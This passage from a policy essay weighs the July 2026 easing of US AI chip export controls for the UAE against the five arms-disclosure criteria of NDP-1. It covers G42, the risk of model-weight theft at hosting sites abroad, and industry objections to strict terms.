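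Cutting off access works only against customers, not against a thief who has the weights or a company that has already collected a million of the model's answers to train its own. It can also frighten loyal customers, as stories about an F-35 "kill switch" did in Europe, and the fear is better founded with an online model.

### The UAE decision under the five criteria

NDP-1 did not apply when the Commerce Department upgraded the UAE's export status on 10 July 2026, because commercial AI chips are not classified military information. The policy's five criteria still help to sort what the government has explained from what it has not.

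The public record is fullest on foreign policy. Besides Emirati help against Iran, the department cited the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. Few observers doubt that the UAE is friendly, but they disagree about its ties with China. Just Security's analysts noted that members of Congress had repeated American intelligence warnings about the UAE's relationship with Beijing, and that the UAE had offered no visible concession on its ties with China or Russia. They also thought the decision could be vulnerable if regional relationships shifted or the leadership in Washington changed.

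The rule does not estimate what a rival would gain if it obtained the chips, and it does not mention model weights. The department may have made such an estimate in private. Critics have made arguments about Chinese access to computing power, but they have not published a figure either.

The Commerce Department addressed only part of the protection problem when it eased export controls for the UAE. It relied on the country's record in controlling sensitive trade, and BIS's press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), also cites the country's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. Both concern goods crossing borders. An official who is good at finding smuggled chips in a port would not necessarily notice an engineer copying a file in a data centre, and the published decision does not address that risk.

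G42's record is disputed. The American Security Project cites reports in 2022 that the company was passing advanced American semiconductors to China, some allegedly to improve missiles. Nobody has publicly proved this. Supporters can treat G42's later moves away from China as evidence that American pressure worked. Sceptics can reply that no independent assessment of its security is public, and that the July rule ended the licence conditions that had kept up the pressure.

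There is more evidence of the benefit to the United States. The department cited existing Emirati investment in the United States, and according to the press release, the UAE "reaffirmed" its commitment to match its AI projects with investment in American AI infrastructure. The word "reaffirmed" suggests that the July concession secured a promise the UAE had already made in May 2025. Just Security's analysts could not see what the United States had received in return.

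Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that the president had made $263 million in connection with the deal. NDP-1 requires a benefit to the United States, and a payment to an official's family would not count as one. Her objection is a reason to itemise the national benefits, though it does not show that they are too small.

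The last criterion limits a disclosure to what its purpose requires. The rule limits who may receive the chips, but not how many they may buy. The approvals of G42 and its affiliate Core42 lapse in April 2027 unless they requalify, but Just Security's analysts wrote that firms like G42 could now buy millions of chips. The exemption also covers software and technology associated with the chips, and it does not draw the distinction that arms officials would between operating and manufacturing information. This may matter little in practice, because other controls may still restrict chip designs and Nvidia is unlikely to give them away.

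The record is therefore strongest on the two criteria that concern relations with the UAE and weakest on the two that concern the technology, though this does not show that the decision was wrong. Arms sales are not much more transparent, since Congress receives a nearly identical paragraph about protection for one buyer after another. But in an arms sale, officials must consider all five criteria, even if the public never sees their reasoning.

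### How the answers change with the arrangement

The foreign policy criterion gives the same result whatever the data centre does, because it concerns the host government. The results for the other four criteria depend on the hosting arrangement.

| Criterion | Selling chips to a local firm | Serving a finished model from an American-run site | Training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage if lost | Computing power, in proportion to the number of chips | One released model, ahead of free ones for some months | An unreleased model and part of the method behind it |
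| Protection | The buyer guards everything | An American firm guards the weights, under local law | The same, with more to steal and more people who need access |
| Benefit | Sales, investment and influence | Faster service for customers, and continuing control | Electricity, capital and speed of construction |
| Limited to its purpose | Yes, if the buyer gets no design data | Yes, if the site holds only the models its customers use | Hardly, because the know-how has to be there |

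Chips sold to an ally look hard to protect, but losing control of them would do fairly limited damage. Training at an American-run site abroad is better protected, but a breach there would do much more damage, so asking only who runs a data centre would make training abroad look safer than it is. Serving a finished model under American operation does reasonably well on both protection and damage, especially if the model is not the newest. The strongest reason for caution in that case is that the host controls the building, its maintenance staff and the electricity.

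The July rule distinguishes between recipients but not between kinds of work, so it exempts OpenAI's chips in Abu Dhabi whether the company uses them to answer customers or to train its next model. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, the main remaining restriction on training is that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will train models for Chinese companies for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That restriction concerns the customer and does not protect an American developer's weights.

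### Objections to the comparison

Many people in the industry would reject applying arms-export practice to AI because AI is a commercial product. Anyone with a credit card can use a leading model, whereas a missile's secrets come from a military laboratory and belong to the state. They are right that ownership differs. The Pentagon can refuse to release a radar because it controls the technology, but a developer owns its model's weights, and no standing American rule restricts where it may keep them.

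The objection is weaker on secrecy. Customers see a closed model's answers but not its weights, just as spectators at an air show see an F-35 but don't learn how its skin works. Arms officials also routinely deal with private property. The Department of Defense directive forbids them to disclose a company's proprietary information without its consent, so a sale that involves such information needs both the company's agreement and the government's. For weights abroad, the company's agreement is now normally enough. The government also doesn't treat commercial AI as an ordinary product. It controls the chips, and BIS presented the November rule as aligning the protections on remote access with those on physical shipments.

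Strict terms could also drive partners to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft and Nvidia made this argument when they lobbied against the Biden administration's chip rules, according to the Emirati newspaper The National (2026). The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (November 2024) likewise warned against an "overprotective stance". The American Security Project thinks broad controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry and gave it influence over AI in the Middle East. It adds that Chinese systems in Gulf infrastructure could be used for surveillance, so losing the market would be a security problem as well as a commercial one.

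The history of arms sales partly supports this objection. Saudi Arabia bought Chinese ballistic missiles after Washington refused to sell it American ones, and Turkey chose a Russian air-defence system partly because it disliked the American terms. But refusing a sale is different from attaching conditions to it, which buyers have sometimes accepted. India went without American encryption equipment for years, then signed the required agreement after winning some promises. G42 gave up Chinese equipment and investments to get American chips. China has also had few advanced AI chips to spare for export, although that is changing.

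Generous terms do not end a partner's search for alternatives either. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, recently increased its investment in a data centre near Paris built around the French developer Mistral. Just Security's analysts saw this as a sign that Gulf investors want options outside both the American and the Chinese systems. The American Security Project worries about losing the Gulf to China, but still concludes that Washington should spell out its security requirements and pay for enforcement. Clear conditions may put off a partner less than vague ones that officials can reinterpret with each shipment.

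The short lead of American models is a reason to protect a few things strictly for a short time. Some people doubt that strict control is worthwhile at all, because they expect a free model to match this autumn's by spring. Their argument is sound for older models, which is why hosting one abroad is a modest risk. It fails for the newest models if they have dangerous skills, because a thief could use them to attack software before defenders have repaired it. It also does not apply to unreleased models, which a thief would have for longer before the public caught up, or to the methods behind them. Chips lose their value more slowly than models do. Nvidia's H100 was the leading chip in 2023, and companies still use it.

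The last objection is that arms-release reviews are too slow for an industry that replaces its products every few months. A year-long review would end after the model it covered had been replaced. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, argued in July that the reviews are too slow even for weapons, and urged Congress to amend the Arms Export Control Act to make sales faster and easier.

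However, the delays come mostly from how the process is organised, not from the questions involved. Most requests already go through without delay because they continue earlier sales. According to GAO, the Pentagon's own review found that none of the statutes and regulations it examined prevented officials from working effectively. The disclosure committee should have ten working days to consider an exception, less than the 30 days the Commerce Department has to approve a new Emirati chip buyer. The department estimated that the wider licence exemptions for the UAE would spare exporters about 50 applications and 25 hours of paperwork a year. That estimate leaves out the weeks or months companies spend waiting for an answer, which is what they complain about.

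Some of the delay would carry over to AI. Arms reviews take longest when the technology is new and the partner's security is in doubt, and both are true of a frontier model in the Gulf. Officials could give AI requests priority, as they did with Ukraine's, but other countries would have to wait. The developer could serve customers remotely or from an older model during the review, so waiting would harm the host country less than it harms an air force that needs missiles.
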